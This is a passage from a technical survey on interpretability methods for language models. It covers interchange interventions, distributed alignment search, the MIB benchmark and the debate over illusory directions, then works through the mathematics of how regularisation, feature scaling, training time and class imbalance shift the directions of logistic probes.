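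This also suggests which direction a one-dimensional search will find. Suppose the output depends on a single reading, $\beta \cdot x$. Then a swap along $u$ changes the reading by the left side of the equation below, and the expected change is the right side:

$$(\beta \cdot u)\,\big(u \cdot (x' - x)\big) = \beta \cdot (x' - x)$$

If the inputs differ in every direction, the equation holds for all pairs only when $u$ is parallel to $\beta$. The search then finds the readout direction, even if the encoding direction is quite different. But if all the differences lie along one line, the equation holds for many values of $u$, some of which have little to do with how the network works.

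### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods on such swaps. In one task the model adds two-digit numbers, and the hypothesised algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, swapping that variable should change the answer from 42 to 32. Other tasks swap the position or letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question, or a city's continent, country or language. Half the city prompts ask about an attribute that wasn't swapped, so their answers should stay the same.

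Distributed alignment search learns its own subspace for each variable. For neurons, principal components and autoencoder latents, Mueller and colleagues learned a mask that selects which ones to swap, using the same expected outputs as supervision. They also tried swapping the whole activation. The table shows interchange accuracies in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

| Variable | Learned subspace | Neurons | Principal components | Latents | Whole activation |
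|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| City's country | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
| City's language | 63 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| Letter of the right answer | 94 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 77 |
| Carrying the one | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

Learned subspaces scored highest in every row, as expected, because they are trained to maximise this score. Mueller and colleagues treat the subspaces' results as an upper bound for methods that find features without supervision. The comparison among the other columns is fairer because the same kind of mask selected the neurons, components and latents. Latents did worse than plain neurons on all six variables. This is a poor result for a method meant to find the model's own units, although it covers only variables that researchers chose in advance.

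A high score in a single layer can mean little. For the letter of the right answer, swapping the whole activation scored 100% in the best layer, because by that layer the activation determines the answer. Low scores are also hard to interpret. For the carry-the-one variable, Gemma-2-2B scored at chance and Llama-3.1-8B did not do much better. These models may not have such a variable, or they may represent it in a way that no linear subspace captures.

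The benchmark didn't include logistic or mean-difference directions, so it can't show which of them comes closer to a learned subspace.

Later entries raised the scores on some variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two extensions of distributed alignment search, both from one team. The simpler one passes the rotated coordinates through a squashing function. In Llama-3.1-8B it scored 84% for continent, 70% for country and 72% for language, but it did no better than the original method on carrying the one. The other adds a small neural network during training and scored about the same on the city variables. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model, an old worry about complex probes.

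### Pathways the model does not normally use

A swap can also succeed by making the network compute its output in a new way. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The third unit carries the number to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always zero.

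Now swap along (0.71, 0.71, 0), which leaves the third unit alone. The first unit differs between the two inputs, so the swap reads a difference there and writes half of it into each of the first two units. The second unit becomes $(x' - x)/2$, and the output is

$$2 \cdot \frac{x' - x}{2} + x = x'$$

The swap works perfectly, although the first two units normally contribute nothing. We can see how from the left side of the earlier equation. If the inputs differ only along $s$, and the output depends only on the component along $\beta$, perpendicular to $s$, then this part of the network normally has no effect on the difference between outputs. But a direction halfway between $s$ and $\beta$ has a component along each, so a swap along it can turn a difference along $s$ into a change along $\beta$, which affects the output.

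This can happen in the MLP, the feed-forward part of each transformer layer. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so changes to the hidden activation along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands some milk to someone, and the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads in GPT-2 Small, which move information between tokens, signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP at layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task.

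The team used distributed alignment search to find one direction for this signal in the hidden units of that MLP and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then swapped the activations' components along each direction between prompts that listed the two names in opposite orders. The table's second column shows the percentage by which the swap reduced the model's average log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average, and a negative value means the log-odds rose. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name.

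| What was swapped | Loss of preference | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the later heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

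The clearest warning is in the third row, where swapping the whole MLP activation, which includes everything the MLP direction could carry, didn't weaken the model's preference at all. Overfitting can't easily explain the first row, because the team tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones.

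The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. Everything that reaches later layers at that token has to pass through the residual stream, so a signal can't bypass the swap. The learned direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with a readout direction, the one that most changes which name the later heads attend to, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Intervention therefore recovered something close to the weights that later parts of the model use, without prior knowledge of those parts.

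### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed distributed alignment search, dispute the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful direction can lie partly along them. In the copying network, they remove the part of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), that has no effect on the output. A swap along the remaining direction has only 20% of the original effect, even though the third unit carries the number.

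The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, and the swap then transfers the number in full. But the same happens with the illusory direction, because removing the part with no effect from either direction leaves a multiple of the readout, (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, compared with 20% for the good one. So Wu and colleagues are right that the test fails in this tiny network, though not for the reason they give. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

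Wu and colleagues also regard 4.2% as a failure to find anything, especially since their own search in the residual stream reached about 70%. They add that a loss of preference can look large when the preference was slight to begin with, but here the model favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average. A 46.7% reduction in log-odds brings this down to about 6 to 1, which is a substantial change from a single direction in a part of the network that normally contributes little.

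Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also learned directions that change a recalled fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Almost any network fits the algorithm "return the source's answer" on one pair, so success on that pair is weak evidence about how a model stores facts.

Both sides accept that the residual-stream direction works and that the MLP direction has some effect. They disagree about whether a pathway that appears only under intervention is evidence about the model's ordinary computation. It isn't useful evidence for someone who wants the direction the model normally uses. Swapping the whole component is an easy way to catch such cases, because a part of the component can't normally carry a signal if the whole has no effect. The exception would be two signals within the component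 that cancel each other out, which Makelov and colleagues consider unlikely to happen repeatedly across MLPs.

### How flexible the search may be

Distributed alignment search assumes that the concept occupies a linear subspace. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the method can instead use any invertible map from activations to variables, it can fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always give different activations, that some activation in each layer can produce each output, and that the network has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps.

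If every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input and calculate any variable from it. After a swap, the map can return whichever activation leads to the expected output, so the map carries out the whole algorithm.

This proves only that a suitable map exists, and finding it from limited data might be impossible. But Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, the maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100% even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. But linear maps, tested in a model with 410 million parameters, came close to perfect interchange accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

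That contrast supports searching for directions, because a single direction is about the least flexible map possible. But the method has to assume that models represent concepts linearly, which the contrast doesn't show. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that represents such a variable non-linearly. However, most searches have been only for linear representations.

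Even linear searches need a control. Geiger and colleagues' search scored no better than chance on small networks with random weights, but the score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input, because a wide random layer contains many accidental mechanisms that the search can exploit. Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, so a high interchange accuracy is stronger evidence if the same search fails on a randomly initialised copy of the model.

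### Small pushes without labels

All these swaps require a hypothesis about the concept. Another family of tests does without one, and measures how strongly the model responds to a small push of size $\varepsilon$ along a candidate direction:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \lVert f(x + \varepsilon u) - f(x) \rVert$$

Here $f$ gives the activation at a late layer. Some researchers measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities instead.

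In superposition, feature directions overlap, so a push in a random direction changes many features slightly. A model that computes reliably despite this overlap has to suppress such small changes, so it should respond very little until the push is large. A push along one feature's direction resembles a real change in that feature, so the model should start responding at a smaller push.

Preliminary experiments on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B are consistent with this for mean differences. The directions came from small sets of matched prompts in English and Mandarin, in Python and Haskell, or about men and women. All three models responded to much smaller pushes along these directions than along random ones. Decoder vectors of autoencoder latents mostly did no better than random directions, even when the latents were active on the prompt. The random directions were differences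 between activations on ordinary texts, which makes them a harder baseline than arbitrary vectors.

The results of these tests depend heavily on the choice of baseline. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that autoencoders' reconstruction errors no longer had an abnormally large effect on the model's predictions when compared with a better baseline. It also found that latents from sparser autoencoders had more influence on the output, so results for one set of latents may not hold for another.

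A strong response to a push along a direction doesn't show which concept the direction represents, or that it represents only one. Changing English to Mandarin probably changes many features, and pushing along all of them at once could easily have more effect than pushing along any single latent. Sensitivity is therefore most useful for choosing which directions to test with swaps, where the researcher has to commit to a concept and the model's output can show that the choice was wrong.

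## How the penalty, feature scaling and training time change the direction

The same labelled activations give different logistic directions depending on the penalty strength, the scaling of the coordinates and the length of training. Anyone who wants to test a probe's direction by intervening on the model must therefore choose one first. For example, the logistic and mean-difference directions in Llama-3.1-8B had an average cosine of only 0.069, but a strong enough L2 penalty on the raw activations would have brought the cosine close to 1.

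### From the mean difference to the widest margin

At the best fit, the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to the weights is zero, which gives

$$\lambda w = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\,x_i$$

Each example therefore contributes to the weights in proportion to the probe's error on it. The intercept carries no penalty, so its derivative gives $\sum_i (y_i - p_i) = 0$, and the errors on positives add up to the same total, $R$, as those on negatives. Let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be weighted class means, in which each example counts in proportion to the size of its error. Then

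$$w = \frac{R}{\lambda}\,\big(m^+ - m^-\big)$$

So every L2-penalised logistic direction is a difference between class means, and the penalty only changes how much each example counts.

With a very strong penalty, the weights are close to zero and the probe gives every example nearly the same probability, $\pi$. All positive examples then have nearly the same error, and so do all negative examples. The weighted means therefore approach ordinary means, and the probe direction approaches the direction of the mean difference $d$.

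A very weak penalty has a different effect if the classes are separable. The weights grow large, and the error on a positive example with score $s$ is about $e^{-s}$. If the positives nearest the boundary score 10, one that scores 20 contributes about 22,000 times less error. As the penalty approaches zero, only the nearest examples determine the boundary, which approaches the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example on either side. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, credit this result to Rosset and colleagues and prove a similar one for gradient descent with no penalty.

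If the classes overlap, the probe's direction approaches that of the ordinary unpenalised fit as the penalty shrinks to zero. If the classes are also Gaussian with the same covariance, the unpenalised direction approaches the Fisher direction as the amount of data grows.

### Why the classes are usually separable

With at least as many dimensions as examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels whatever. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, give a one-line proof. Stack the activations as the rows of a matrix $X$, and let $t$ be the vector of labels, written as +1 and −1. If the rows are linearly independent, the weights

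$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\, t$$

satisfy $Xw = t$, so every example gets exactly the right score. A thousand activations with 4,096 coordinates each will normally be linearly independent, and a probe can then separate them even if someone has assigned the labels by tossing a coin.

The classes are still likely to be separable when there are somewhat more examples than dimensions. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) describes an older result by Cover that, in large problems with random, balanced labels, the classes are almost surely separable if there are fewer than two examples per dimension. The paper shows that, for Gaussian activations, this limit is higher when the labels depend on the activations or when one class is rarer. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) shows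 that, with a strong signal, the classes can be separable even when examples far outnumber dimensions.

*RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested linear classifiers on language-model activations from six datasets and 28 layers. The classifiers made no training errors in 152 of the 168 dataset-layer combinations. More of the combinations may be linearly separable, since some of the fits stopped before converging.

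Wu and colleagues note that in high dimensions, the widest-margin boundary is often equally far from every training example. All training positives then get one score and all training negatives another. This removes all variation within each class from the training scores, including chance variation that won't recur in new data. They prove that for a broad class of problems with noisy labels, any probe that fits every training label needs exponentially many examples to come close to the lowest possible error rate, while gradient descent stopped at the right time needs only polynomially many.

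### Training time

Training a probe by gradient descent from zero weights changes its direction in much the same way as gradually weakening the penalty. If the classes are balanced or the activations have a mean of zero, the first step is along the mean difference, because the probe initially assigns every example the same probability. Later steps give increasing influence to examples that the probe still misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

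On separable data, Soudry and colleagues show that after $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat w$ points in the widest-margin direction and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The distance from the final direction therefore shrinks like $1/\log t$. Halving it could mean going from a thousand steps to a million. The training loss falls much faster, like $1/t$, so a program that stops when the loss is tiny may return a direction that is still turning.

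Wu and colleagues compare early stopping with a penalty by matching $t$ steps of size $\eta$ to a penalty strength of $1/(\eta t)$, for a loss averaged over the examples. If the steps are small enough, the two weight vectors are within 45 degrees of each other. This is a worst-case bound, and on separable data the two directions eventually converge. But 45 degrees is more than the 28 degrees between the Fisher direction and the concept in the earlier worked example, so early stopping isn't a reliable way to reproduce the direction that a particular penalty gives.

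The rule for stopping training can also change the direction. As the weights grow, wrong predictions on new examples become more confident and add more to the loss, so validation loss can rise even while the error rate falls. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network whose validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Stopping a probe at the lowest validation loss may therefore give a different direction from stopping it at the lowest error rate.

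The training algorithm can also change the direction. Soudry and colleagues multiplied one coordinate of a small dataset by 20 and compared ordinary gradient descent with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each coordinate. Both classified every example correctly, but after two million passes Adam still hadn't converged to the widest-margin direction. With an L2 penalty, the loss has only one minimum, so any method that runs to convergence will find the same weights.

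### Angles along the path

Logistic regression has no simple formula for the directions between the two ends. Ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares with an L2 penalty, has an exact one. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero gives

$$(\Sigma_{\text{tot}} + \lambda I)\,w = \pi(1-\pi)\,d$$

As in Haufe and colleagues' conversion, replacing $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ with the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ only changes the multiple of $d$, so

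$$w \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

Ridge regression divides the mean difference along each principal axis of the within-class scatter by the variance along that axis plus $\lambda$. Where the variance is much larger than $\lambda$, this is nearly the same as dividing by the variance alone, as the Fisher direction does. Where the variances are much smaller than $\lambda$, ridge regression divides every component of the mean difference by about the same number, so their relative sizes barely change. The penalty therefore determines how much variance a nuisance feature must have before the probe cancels it.

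In the worked example, the concept lies along (1, 0), a nuisance feature lies at 60 degrees to it, and the direction is proportional to (3.25 + λ, −1.73). The last column of the table shows how adding enough of this direction to raise the concept by 1 changes the nuisance feature.

| Penalty strength λ | Angle from the concept | AUROC | Change in the nuisance feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28° | 0.993 | −0.47 |
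| 1 | 22° | 0.989 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 7° | 0.937 | −0.14 |
| Infinite | 0° | 0.897 | 0 |

The within-class variance is 4.25 along the nuisance feature and 0.25 at right angles to it. A penalty of 10 exceeds both, so the difference between them has little effect on the probe's direction. These values of $\lambda$ apply only to ridge regression in these units, and a logistic probe with the same $\lambda$ would have a different angle.

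A penalty also introduces error into Haufe and colleagues' conversion from weights to an encoding direction, which multiplies the weights by the total covariance. The result lies exactly along the concept at $\lambda = 0$, but tilts towards the nuisance feature by 15 degrees at $\lambda = 1$ and 33 degrees at $\lambda = 10$. Fitting with a penalty only partly divides by the covariance, so multiplying by the full covariance overcorrects. The error can be small, as it was in Haufe and colleagues' simulations.

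### Rescaling the coordinates

A coordinate with large values can affect the score with only a small weight, so an L2 penalty hardly limits its effect. The direction therefore depends on the units. In a two-dimensional simulation, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the concept's coordinate by 1,000. The logistic weight on it shrank in inverse proportion, and the weight vector turned away from the concept. They add that people who train probes on image networks commonly skip rescaling.

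Many researchers standardise first, dividing each coordinate $j$ by its standard deviation $s_j$. The mean difference in the new coordinates is $d_j/s_j$, so that is also the direction of a strongly penalised probe. To give the same scores on the original activations, we have to divide each weight by $s_j$ once more:

$$w_j \propto \frac{d_j}{s_j^2}$$

The strong-penalty limit is now the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance. If the mean difference is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the weights are proportional to (1, 0.11), 39 degrees away from the mean difference.

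This direction resembles the Fisher direction but ignores correlations between coordinates, so it can't cancel a nuisance feature by subtracting one coordinate from another. In the worked example, the classes have the same mean on the second coordinate, so the strongly penalised probe gives that coordinate no weight, with or without standardising. The Fisher direction does use it, to cancel the nuisance feature.

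There are two ways to convert a standardised vector back to the original units, because standardising scales weights and displacements inversely. Dividing by $s_j$ preserves the scores, while multiplying by $s_j$ preserves the displacement. Two papers can therefore train identical probes and report quite different directions. Under a strong penalty, multiplying recovers the mean difference exactly. Gao and colleagues divide, which suits detection, and then use the same vector for steering.

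### Other kinds of penalty

The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights instead of their squares, gives different directions at the extremes of penalty strength. A strong enough L1 penalty sets every weight to zero. As it weakens, the first weight to become nonzero is the one for the coordinate on which the class means differ most, so the direction starts out along that single coordinate of the activation. Rosset and colleagues found that as the penalty approaches zero on separable data, the boundary again approaches one with the widest margin, but the margin is measured using a different distance that depends on the choice of axes.

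Rotating the activations rotates an L2-penalised direction by the same amount. But rotating the worked example by 30 degrees would leave a strongly L1-penalised direction on one of the axes, 30 degrees from the concept. An L1 penalty makes most sense when individual coordinates are meaningful, as researchers hope autoencoder latents are.

A penalty can also apply to the scores instead of the weights. Label smoothing, a common example, penalises extreme scores by training the probe on targets such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* that this changes the direction in a way that a weight penalty does not. Each example's loss now has its minimum at a finite score, so the best weights bring all the positives as close as possible to one score and all the negatives as close as possible to its opposite. This makes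 the spread within each class small compared with the gap between the classes, as the Fisher direction does. For Gaussian data, they prove that the probe direction and the Fisher direction are the same.

The strength of such a penalty has little effect on the direction. In Beck and colleagues' simulations with non-Gaussian noise, the direction changed abruptly when they introduced a small penalty on the scores, but increasing the penalty further changed little except the length of the weight vector. So "regularised logistic regression" can give a direction close to the mean difference or one close to the Fisher direction, depending on what the penalty applies to.

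### Tuning the penalty in language models

Gao and colleagues tested how much the penalty matters. They trained probes at every layer of six instruction-tuned models: three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, Gemma-7B, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. They used six datasets, including film-review sentiment, sarcastic headlines, hate speech, and true and false statements about cities.

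Their method, RAPTOR, standardises the activations and tries 100 penalty strengths, from 10,000 down to 0.01 in the summed form of the loss used so far. It keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, then refits the probe with the validation examples included. One comparison probe always uses $\lambda = 1$, the default in the scikit-learn library. The other comparison classifier uses the mean difference, with its threshold halfway between the class means.

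To measure stability, they removed a random 20% of the data and recomputed the direction. They repeated this 20 times and averaged the absolute cosines between all pairs of directions. They did this for three of the models, which gave 18 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the median stability for those 18 and the accuracy over all 36 combinations.

| Method | Accuracy, average layer | Accuracy, best layer | Stability |
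|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned penalty | 81.9% | 86.6% | 0.90 |
| Fixed penalty | 78.3% | 83.6% | 0.81 |
| Mean difference | 74.7% | 82.7% | 0.99 |

Tuning improved both accuracy and stability over the fixed penalty, and stability improved in 15 of the 18 combinations. Accuracy improved most on hard tasks. In the best layer of Llama-3.1-8B, tuning raised accuracy on hate speech from 69.8% to 77.0%, but it made no real difference on statements about cities, where the fixed penalty already reached 99.8%. The mean difference is at a disadvantage in the accuracy columns, because the midpoint between the class means may be a poor threshold even if the direction ranks the examples well.

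Any two of the runs behind the stability scores share about 80% of their examples, so probes trained on entirely separate data would agree less. Gao and colleagues also used the ordinary cosine on weights converted back to the original units. That conversion enlarges the weights on coordinates that barely vary, so a few such coordinates can dominate the cosine.

Their theory explains why a penalty can make the direction more stable. They assume Gaussian activations with independent coordinates of equal variance, and labels that depend on the score along some true weight vector. They split the probe's weights into a part along the true vector, of length $\alpha$, and a part perpendicular to it, of length $\sigma$. The cosine between the probe and the true vector is then

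$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

The perpendicular part comes from chance patterns in the training examples. In high dimensions, two probes trained on separate samples have perpendicular parts that are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so the cosine between the probes is about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2 + \sigma^2}$$

This is the square of the previous expression. By this formula, a stability of 0.90 would put a probe about 18 degrees from the true vector, and a stability of 0.81 about 26 degrees. With overlapping samples, the real angles would be larger.

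The penalty strength affects both parts, and accuracy and stability depend on the ratio $\alpha/\sigma$. The theory predicts that accuracy at a given penalty depends on the number of examples per dimension. On real activations from two models, the predicted and measured accuracies across sample sizes had a median rank correlation of 0.86. However, Gao and colleagues report each case at the penalty that gave the best agreement.

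Probes and mean differences disagree mainly because probes cancel nuisance features, which the assumption of equal, independent variances rules out. Under that assumption, every penalty would give the mean difference if data were unlimited. In real activations, increasing the penalty reduces noise but also changes the direction the probe would have with unlimited data. The theory accounts for the noise reduction but not for this change in direction.

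### Is the most accurate penalty the right one?

Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy makes sense for monitoring if the validation texts resemble those the probe will be run on. This method is much harder to justify when the goal is to find an encoding direction. In the worked example, with unlimited data, the most accurate ridge probe has no penalty, and its direction is the furthest from the concept's. Pahde and colleagues found the same conflict between separating the classes and aligning with the concept in image networks.

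With limited data, tuning may favour a strong penalty because it suppresses noise. The probe direction then depends on the size of the dataset. With ten times as many examples, tuning would probably select a weaker penalty relative to the data and give a direction that leans further away from the nuisance features, even though the model hasn't changed.

Accuracy also gives little guidance about the exact direction. It is highest at the Fisher direction, where its slope is zero, so small rotations barely reduce it. In the worked example, penalties of 0 and 1 give directions 6 degrees apart, with accuracies of 96% and 95%, a difference of two or three examples in a validation set of 200. When several penalties tie, the choice depends on a convention. Gao and colleagues' search starts with the strongest penalty and changes only for a strict improvement, so ties favour directions closer to the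 strong-penalty limit. A search in the opposite order would report a different direction with the same validation accuracy.

Stability isn't a good criterion for identifying a feature either. The mean difference was the most stable method in the table, but it would be just as stable if it included a confound. The misleading weights in Haufe and colleagues' simulations were also stable.

A logistic direction therefore depends on both the model's activations and the choices made in fitting. The mean difference has no penalty to choose. Someone who needs the logistic direction itself can fit it on each half of the data over a wide range of penalties. Disagreement between the halves at the same penalty shows how much of the direction is noise. If the halves agree but the direction still changes with the penalty, the probe is cancelling real variation in the activations.

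## How class balance changes the direction

Bad behaviour is usually rare, so someone training a probe to detect it may have thousands of ordinary transcripts and only ten bad ones. A probe trained on all of these transcripts may have a different direction from one trained on the ten bad transcripts and just ten ordinary ones. In one textbook case, though, the direction is the same either way.

### When only the intercept moves

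Let $\pi$ be the share of positive examples, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the densities of the positive and negative activations. Glasserman and Li (2021), in *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance*, write the log odds that an activation $x$ is positive as

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$$

The class share appears only in the first term, which is the same for every activation. If the second term is linear in $x$, as it is for two Gaussians with the same covariance, logistic regression can match the log odds exactly. With unlimited data and no regularization penalty, changing the class share then changes only the intercept and leaves the weights the same. For example, going from 50% positives to 1% lowers the intercept by about 4.6.

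With limited data, the weights also get noisier as the classes become less balanced. *The Limit Imbalanced Logistic Regression by Binary Predictors* (Runge, 2017) studies a special case with yes-or-no features in which copying every negative example ten times provably changes only the intercept. In simulations of this case with 100,000 examples, estimates of a weight whose true value was 0.25 had a standard deviation of 0.03 when the classes were equal in size. At about 1,000 negatives per positive, the standard deviation was 0.53, about twice the true weight, although the average estimate was still within about 0.02 of the true value.

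Theory gives some reason to hope that language models fit the textbook case. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu and colleagues prove that, for texts that differ in only one concept, the log odds of that concept are approximately linear in the model's final-layer activations. But the proof assumes that the model predicts the next token perfectly and that a text almost determines its concepts. It also doesn't cover the middle layers, where most people train probes.

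If the log odds aren't linear, no weights can match them everywhere. The best fit then has larger errors in some regions and smaller errors in others, and the class shares affect how much each region counts. The log odds can be nonlinear when the two classes have different covariances. For example, honest answers might vary over every topic, while the lies in a dataset all come from a few scripted situations.

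### The limit of extreme imbalance

Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens to an unpenalised fit when the number of negatives grows without limit and the positives stay fixed. The intercept falls towards minus infinity, but the weights usually settle on a finite vector $w$ that satisfies

$$\bar x_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}_0\big[x\,e^{w\cdot x}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{w\cdot x}\big]}$$

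Here $\bar x_1$ is the mean of the positive examples and $\mathbb{E}_0$ is an average over the negatives, which are the majority class. The right side is the mean of the negatives when each one is weighted by $e^{w\cdot x}$. Statisticians call this weighting an exponential tilt, and $w$ is the vector for which it moves the mean of the negatives to the mean of the positives.

The error-weighted class means from the discussion of penalties explain this result. Without a penalty, the fit makes the two weighted means equal. When positives are extremely rare, the probe gives every example a probability close to zero. Its error on each positive is then close to 1, so the positives get nearly equal weight and their weighted mean is close to their ordinary mean. Its error on a negative is the probability it assigns, which is approximately proportional to $e^{w\cdot x}$.

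The positives therefore affect the weights only through their mean. Owen checked this on 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active against a drug target. He replaced all 608 with a single point at their mean and fitted the model again. The new scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old ones.

If the majority is Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, tilting it by $w$ moves its mean by $\Sigma_0 w$, so the limit is

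$$w = \Sigma_0^{-1}(\bar x_1 - \mu_0)$$

This looks like the Fisher direction, but it uses only the majority class's covariance. It holds for any shape of the minority class. Glasserman and Li describe the fit as behaving as if the rare examples came from the distribution that is closest to the majority's among those with the rare examples' mean. They prove that a broad family of other loss functions has the same limit. The exponential loss used in AdaBoost, a method for combining weak classifiers, has a different limit.

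### A direction that turns by 62 degrees

Suppose two Gaussian classes have means that differ by (1, 1). The first class has covariance diag(1, 4), so its coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4. The second class has covariance diag(4, 1). The probe is fit on unlimited data with no regularization penalty.

Owen's formula divides the mean difference by the dominant class's variances, so the weights are (1, ¼) when the first class dominates and (¼, 1) when the second does. With classes of equal size, swapping the two coordinates and the two labels leaves the problem unchanged, so the weights must be equal. The table gives angles from the first axis.

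| Class shares | Logistic direction | Mean difference | AUROC of the logistic direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class dominates | 14° | 45° | 0.71 |
| Equal | 45° | 45° | 0.74 |
| Second class dominates | 76° | 45° | 0.71 |

The logistic direction turns by 62 degrees although neither class has changed. The AUROC changes by only 0.03, so someone who checked only the probe's performance would hardly notice. (These values come from the Gaussian formula for AUROC, with the average of the two classes' covariances in place of the shared one.)

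The Fisher direction also depends on class balance if the researcher pools the two covariances in proportion to class size. With 90% of the examples in the first class, the pooled covariance is diag(1.3, 3.7) and the Fisher direction lies at 19 degrees.

The mean difference stays at 45 degrees because each class mean is an average within its own class. But its estimate gets noisier as the same total number of examples is split less evenly, because the sampling variance is proportional to $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$, where $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the class sizes. The estimated direction is typically off by about 4 degrees with 500 examples of each class, and by about 20 degrees with 990 of one and 10 of the other.

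### How close real probes come to the limit

Owen's theorem requires the majority's tails to be light enough that the tilted averages are finite. It also requires the majority to surround the minority's mean, meaning that in every direction from that mean, some fixed share of the majority lies at least a fixed distance away.

Owen gives a one-dimensional example of each failure. In the first, the negatives follow a Cauchy distribution, which has very heavy tails, and the weight shrinks towards zero as negatives are added. In the second, the negatives are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two positives are at 0.5 and 2. The positives have a mean of 1.25, which no reweighting of numbers between 0 and 1 can match, so the weight grows without limit, from 2.9 with ten negatives to 9.5 with 100,000.

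A probe's training set often fails the second condition too. A thousand negatives in a 4,096-dimensional space can't surround any point, because they don't vary at all along thousands of directions.

Even when both conditions hold, getting close to the limit may take a very large number of negatives. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) shows that for a Gaussian majority, the number needed grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the means. If the minority's mean is three standard deviations from the majority's, the paper's variance formula gives about eight million negatives to estimate a weight of 3 with a standard error of 0.1, though its own rougher estimate is 100 million. Ying and colleagues measured distances of more than 20 standard deviations on every dataset they used. Such measurements tend to be too high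 when there are fewer examples than dimensions, but the true distances would have to be far smaller for a realistic number of negatives to be enough.

So the theorem is best read as showing which way imbalance pushes a probe's direction. As the majority class grows, the direction depends more on that class's covariance and less on how the minority examples are arranged.

### Rare classes with several clusters

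A fit that uses only the average of the rare class ignores any structure within that class. In *Issues using Logistic Regression for Highly Imbalanced data*, Li, Adams and Bellotti (2017) simulated 10,000 negatives around the origin and 100 positives in two tight clusters on opposite sides of it. Logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.503, about chance. Separating the two clusters and then fitting a three-class model raised the AUROC to 0.684.

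This example doesn't isolate the effect of imbalance, though. Both classes are symmetric around the same mean, so the best linear weights are zero at any class balance.

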